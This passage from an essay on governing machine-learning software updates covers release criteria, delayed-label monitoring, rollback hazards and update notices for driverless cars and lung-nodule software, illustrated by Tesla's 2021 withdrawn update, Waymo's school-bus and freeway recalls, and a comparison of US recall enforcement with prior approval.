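The board also decides how to release the new version. It can cap the fleet's mileage, divide the miles among cities, exclude conditions such as denser fog, and schedule the rollout. A cap limits the harm from a wrong prediction. If a release might cause a serious crash every 10 million miles, a cap of 2 million miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes to 0.2.

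No criterion formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so. Other companies seem to work similarly. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of testing at several companies, found that release depends on requirements, measurements and engineering judgment, with no universal threshold. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready.

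Outsiders can check only part of this. Waymo has published the criteria but not the full set of targets, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular release met them. The people who independently review the safety case are Waymo employees. But the company publishes crash data, and its recall reports give the dates its committees met and what they decided. Waymo has also filed a map of its ODD, as approved by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), with the state's utilities commission. To test the procedure, a regulator could choose a past release at random and ask for its targets, the date the board approved them, and the results.

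A carmaker with a smaller team needs someone other than the detector's developers to approve each release, and someone on duty at all hours with the authority to stop a release, but it does not need three committees.

### Monitoring when the right answers come late

When a car fails to detect a pedestrian or the nodule software misses a nodule, the system does not record the error. The manufacturer finds out only if somebody labels the footage or the patient has another test. Confirming a nodule may take six months. If the manufacturer updates the software every six weeks, it will have released four newer versions by then.

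The answers that do arrive can also be misleading. Suppose 1,000 patients have nodules and the software marks 900 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. Doctors order a CT scan for 95% of the marked patients but only 20% of the others. The scans confirm 855 nodules that the software found and 20 that it missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%. If an update lowers the true sensitivity to 80%, the same calculation gives 95%, so a drop of 10 points looks like a drop of 3. To avoid this, the manufacturer can pay for experts to review a random sample of unmarked images.

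While it waits for labels, a manufacturer can measure drift, meaning a change in the data the model receives or in its outputs. It might track the brightness of camera images, the share of images that the car rejects as unfamiliar, or the average confidence score. These measures are easy to compute, but they produce many false alarms. If a carmaker checks 50 measures a day, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will average about 15 false alarms a month. Real drift can also be harmless. The first snow changes every image, for example, but the detector may still work. Drift measures can also miss a failure. If the detector misses everyone riding a new kind of scooter, the averages barely change when there are only a few riders.

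A drift alarm is therefore a better reason to label more data than to withdraw an update. The manufacturer may need to reset the reference for the model's outputs after each release, like the thresholds for leading indicators, but can keep the old reference for the images.

Small groups of patients are harder to monitor. Suppose the manufacturer confirms 200 nodules a month, 20 of them in patients with emphysema, and expects the software to miss two of those 20. If nothing had changed, an alert set to go off at five or more misses would do so in 4% of months. But if sensitivity in this group fell from 90% to 75%, the alert would go off in only 59% of months. Combining data from several months helps, even across versions if the manufacturer has shown that they handle this group in the same way.

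Appendix A of the FDA's guidance on change control plans contains questions that a manufacturer can use to check its monitoring. They cover how it will track adverse events for each update, how it will notice changes in particular groups of patients, and what it will do if a new version causes more adverse events than earlier ones. Another is about diagnostic errors that are not serious enough to count as adverse events. These errors are useful for monitoring because they are more common, but the manufacturer will hear of them only if they are easy to report. The guidance also includes a question about how users will see the version number when they review a result. If the number appears beside each result, a radiologist can include it in a complaint.

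Raw counts for each version are not enough to compare them, because one version may have read more scans than the other. A new version with 12 complaints has twice the complaint rate of an old version with 30 if it has read a fifth as many scans.

### When going back is safe

The last monitoring question in the FDA's appendix is whether the manufacturer has criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, or returning devices to an earlier version. Rollback is fastest when the manufacturer has kept the old version and nothing else has changed. The old version has a known record, and engineers can restore it before they understand the fault.

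A rollback can create a new hazard if other parts changed along with the detector. For example, a carmaker might raise the core's braking threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 because the new detector gives higher confidence scores. If it later restores the old detector, it has to restore the old threshold too. Otherwise the car will brake for too few pedestrians, and nobody will have tested that combination. Maps cause a similar problem for driverless cars. After Waymo recalled its vehicles because they might drive into standing water, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps as an interim remedy, according to a letter from NHTSA. A later rollback that also restored the old maps would remove part of that protection.

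Users also adapt to an update. Suppose the old nodule software often missed nodules behind the heart and the new version finds them. After a few months, radiologists may look less carefully there. If the manufacturer then restores the old software, it will often miss those nodules again, and radiologists may not go back to checking as carefully as before. A rollback can also bring back a security flaw that the update had fixed, or leave a hospital with software that cannot read images from its new scanner.

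The alternatives to a rollback are to correct the new version, switch off the function, or restrict where it works. Switching off emergency braking leaves pedestrians without that protection, so it makes sense only for a short time or when the fault is severe. Before each release, a manufacturer should decide which of these options is available and test the rollback on a few cars, because an untested rollback may fail when it is first used.

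### What to tell users about an update

A radiologist who sees a different result for the same scan after an update may not be able to find out why. Philosophers call this update opacity. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that it matters because people learn over time when to trust a system, and an update can make what they have learned wrong without their noticing. They describe three ways in which information about a change can fail to help:

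- nobody recorded it in a usable form;
- it exists, but the user cannot reach it in time, for instance during emergency care; or
- the user can read it, but it is too technical or too detailed to act on.

Without notice of changes, users rely on outdated experience of the system, but they would soon stop reading notices about every change. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds, under which the manufacturer would record every change but tell each group of users only about those large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. They also point out that the EU AI Act does not solve the problem, since a change can be too small to require a new assessment and still alter how users should interpret the system's results.

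For the nodule software, the manufacturer might notify radiologists when sensitivity in any listed group changes by more than 2 percentage points, or when more than 5% of a fixed set of scans get a different result. The second rule would catch an update that leaves accuracy the same but makes different mistakes. The manufacturer should measure both against the version described in its last notice, so that small changes cannot accumulate unannounced. A notice could be as short as "finds more nodules behind the heart, but gives more false alarms in patients with emphysema." The proposal is a framework with a medical example, and the right thresholds would depend on how real users respond.

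Drivers need less detail, but they should know if an update makes the car brake in situations where it did not before, or no longer brake where it used to. They should also be told about a rollback, which manufacturers may be less eager to announce.

### Tesla's withdrawn update of October 2021

Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla released new software to customers testing its "Full Self-Driving" beta. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. This is the company's account, as given in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

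Because of the update, two computer chips could lose contact when the car woke from a low-power mode. The neural networks that process video then ran less regularly, and the car sometimes wrongly calculated that another vehicle was moving toward it. Retraining did not cause the fault. Testing the networks on stored images would not have found it, because the error came from the timing of their runs.

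By Sunday evening, engineers could reproduce the fault. They tested a correction overnight and began installing it on Monday morning, a day and a half after the original release. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to recall 11,728 cars. The company knew of 39 customer reports and no crashes.

Tesla's own engineers checked the fix by trying to reproduce the fault, and they could not. This is good evidence that the fix worked, because they had been able to trigger the fault reliably before the correction. The limited release also worked as intended, partly because drivers easily notice false braking. If the update had instead made the cars miss pedestrians, a Sunday without reported problems would have been little evidence that it was safe.

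### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus whose red lights are flashing. In some cases Waymo's robotaxis stopped, or began to, and then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes classified a car as being in the school bus's way and made it move off.

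An update to one component had therefore caused an old, unchanged feature to misbehave, much as Sculley and colleagues warned. Two of Waymo's release criteria also conflict here, because one covers cars that hold up traffic and the other covers obedience to traffic rules. Testing either alone might not have exposed the fault.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. The company identified the cause in October, while analyzing a rise in such events. It decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. By then it had received 12 citations connected with the fault. On 2 December it decided on the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. There were no collisions.

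Waymo validated the fix before installing it, but the stronger check came from outside the company. School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record illegal passing. The Austin school district reported 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo had told it that the software was fixed, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. In an email from NHTSA, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it had stopped driving when children were traveling to and from school. Waymo thought its fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

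Violations continued after the recall, and by late January the district had counted 23, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents, including two from January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

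These later incidents may have a different cause, which NHTSA is trying to establish. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. The rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, for each software version, would be much better evidence.

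### Waymo's freeway recalls

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars either failed to recognize the construction or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the report does not attribute the failures to a particular update. Waymo installed a correction between 16 and 29 June, finishing 11 weeks after the first event, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

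California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. One incident involved three cars on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once over closed freeway lanes and once over police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A remedy for the closed-lane fault was still in development (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

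Rolling back one release would not have helped, because the fault did not come from a single release. Restricting the ODD to exclude freeways did work, because it kept the cars out of closed freeway lanes. Deciding when to lift the restriction was difficult. A few months without incidents would be weak evidence if the cars seldom met a closure, so Waymo would need to know how many closures they had handled correctly, or stage some on a test track.

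### How US recall law treats a software fix

In American law, a recall begins when a manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a vehicle has a safety defect or does not meet a federal standard. The manufacturer must then report the problem and remedy it free of charge. An over-the-air update counts as a remedy, so the car need not go back to a dealer, but the manufacturer must still report the safety defect. Tesla had begun installing its fix the day before it decided on a recall, and Waymo had finished installing its school-bus fix two weeks before it decided on one.

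A recall is useful even after the fix because the report records which versions had the fault, what caused it, and what the company knew on each date. Without Waymo's report, outsiders would have had little chance of connecting the school-bus incidents with the August release. Manufacturers normally have to notify owners too, but Waymo did not because it owns all its cars.

NHTSA does not have to approve a software fix before the manufacturer installs it. The agency can ask questions afterward and open a recall query if problems continue, as it did with the school buses a year after Waymo installed the fix. If the final remedy is not ready, a manufacturer can start with an interim one, such as the weather limits for flooded roads, but must later describe the final remedy to the agency.

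### Can enforcement replace prior approval?

Supporters of the American system can point to Tesla's 2021 update. A regulator that needed weeks to approve each version would have delayed the correction as well as the faulty release. It might also have missed the fault, which appeared only when a car woke from certain modes. Manufacturers can also learn much faster from real roads than an authority can from a file of test results.

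That argument works best for faults that are frequent, easy to notice and quick to reverse. Ghost braking fits this description, at least when many drivers complain at once, but complaints can also build up slowly. In a separate case, NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 into unexpected braking in Teslas using driver assistance, after complaints had risen from 99 to 314 in about seven weeks, according to its summary. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, there is often no complaint, so an update that doubled such misses could remain in use until people were hurt.

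Enforcement also depends on who observes the failures. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided evidence that violations continued after the fix, but few other kinds of mistake have cameras in place to record them. The manufacturer also usually judges first whether a fault is a safety defect, so it controls the early response.

Prior approval can also miss faults, because an approver may test the wrong things. An approver in August 2025 would have caught the school-bus fault only by testing the new prediction software and the old priority feature together with a stopped school bus. But once a fault is known, an approver can require every later version to pass a test for it, whereas enforcement alone leaves the company to decide whether to run that test.

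California's permit combines the two approaches. The DMV gives permission in advance and does not approve each update, but it can quickly withdraw part of that permission. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV's freeway restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo therefore has to show that its fix works, whereas under a recall query NHTSA has to investigate whether the fix failed.

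For routine retraining, enforcement after release could reasonably replace approval of each version if the manufacturer released updates in stages, gave the regulator incident data for every version, and had to stop a release when the regulator told it to. Enforcement is a poor substitute for approval when an update widens the operational design domain (ODD) or could cause rare but fatal errors, because the regulator would act only after the harm that approval is supposed to prevent.
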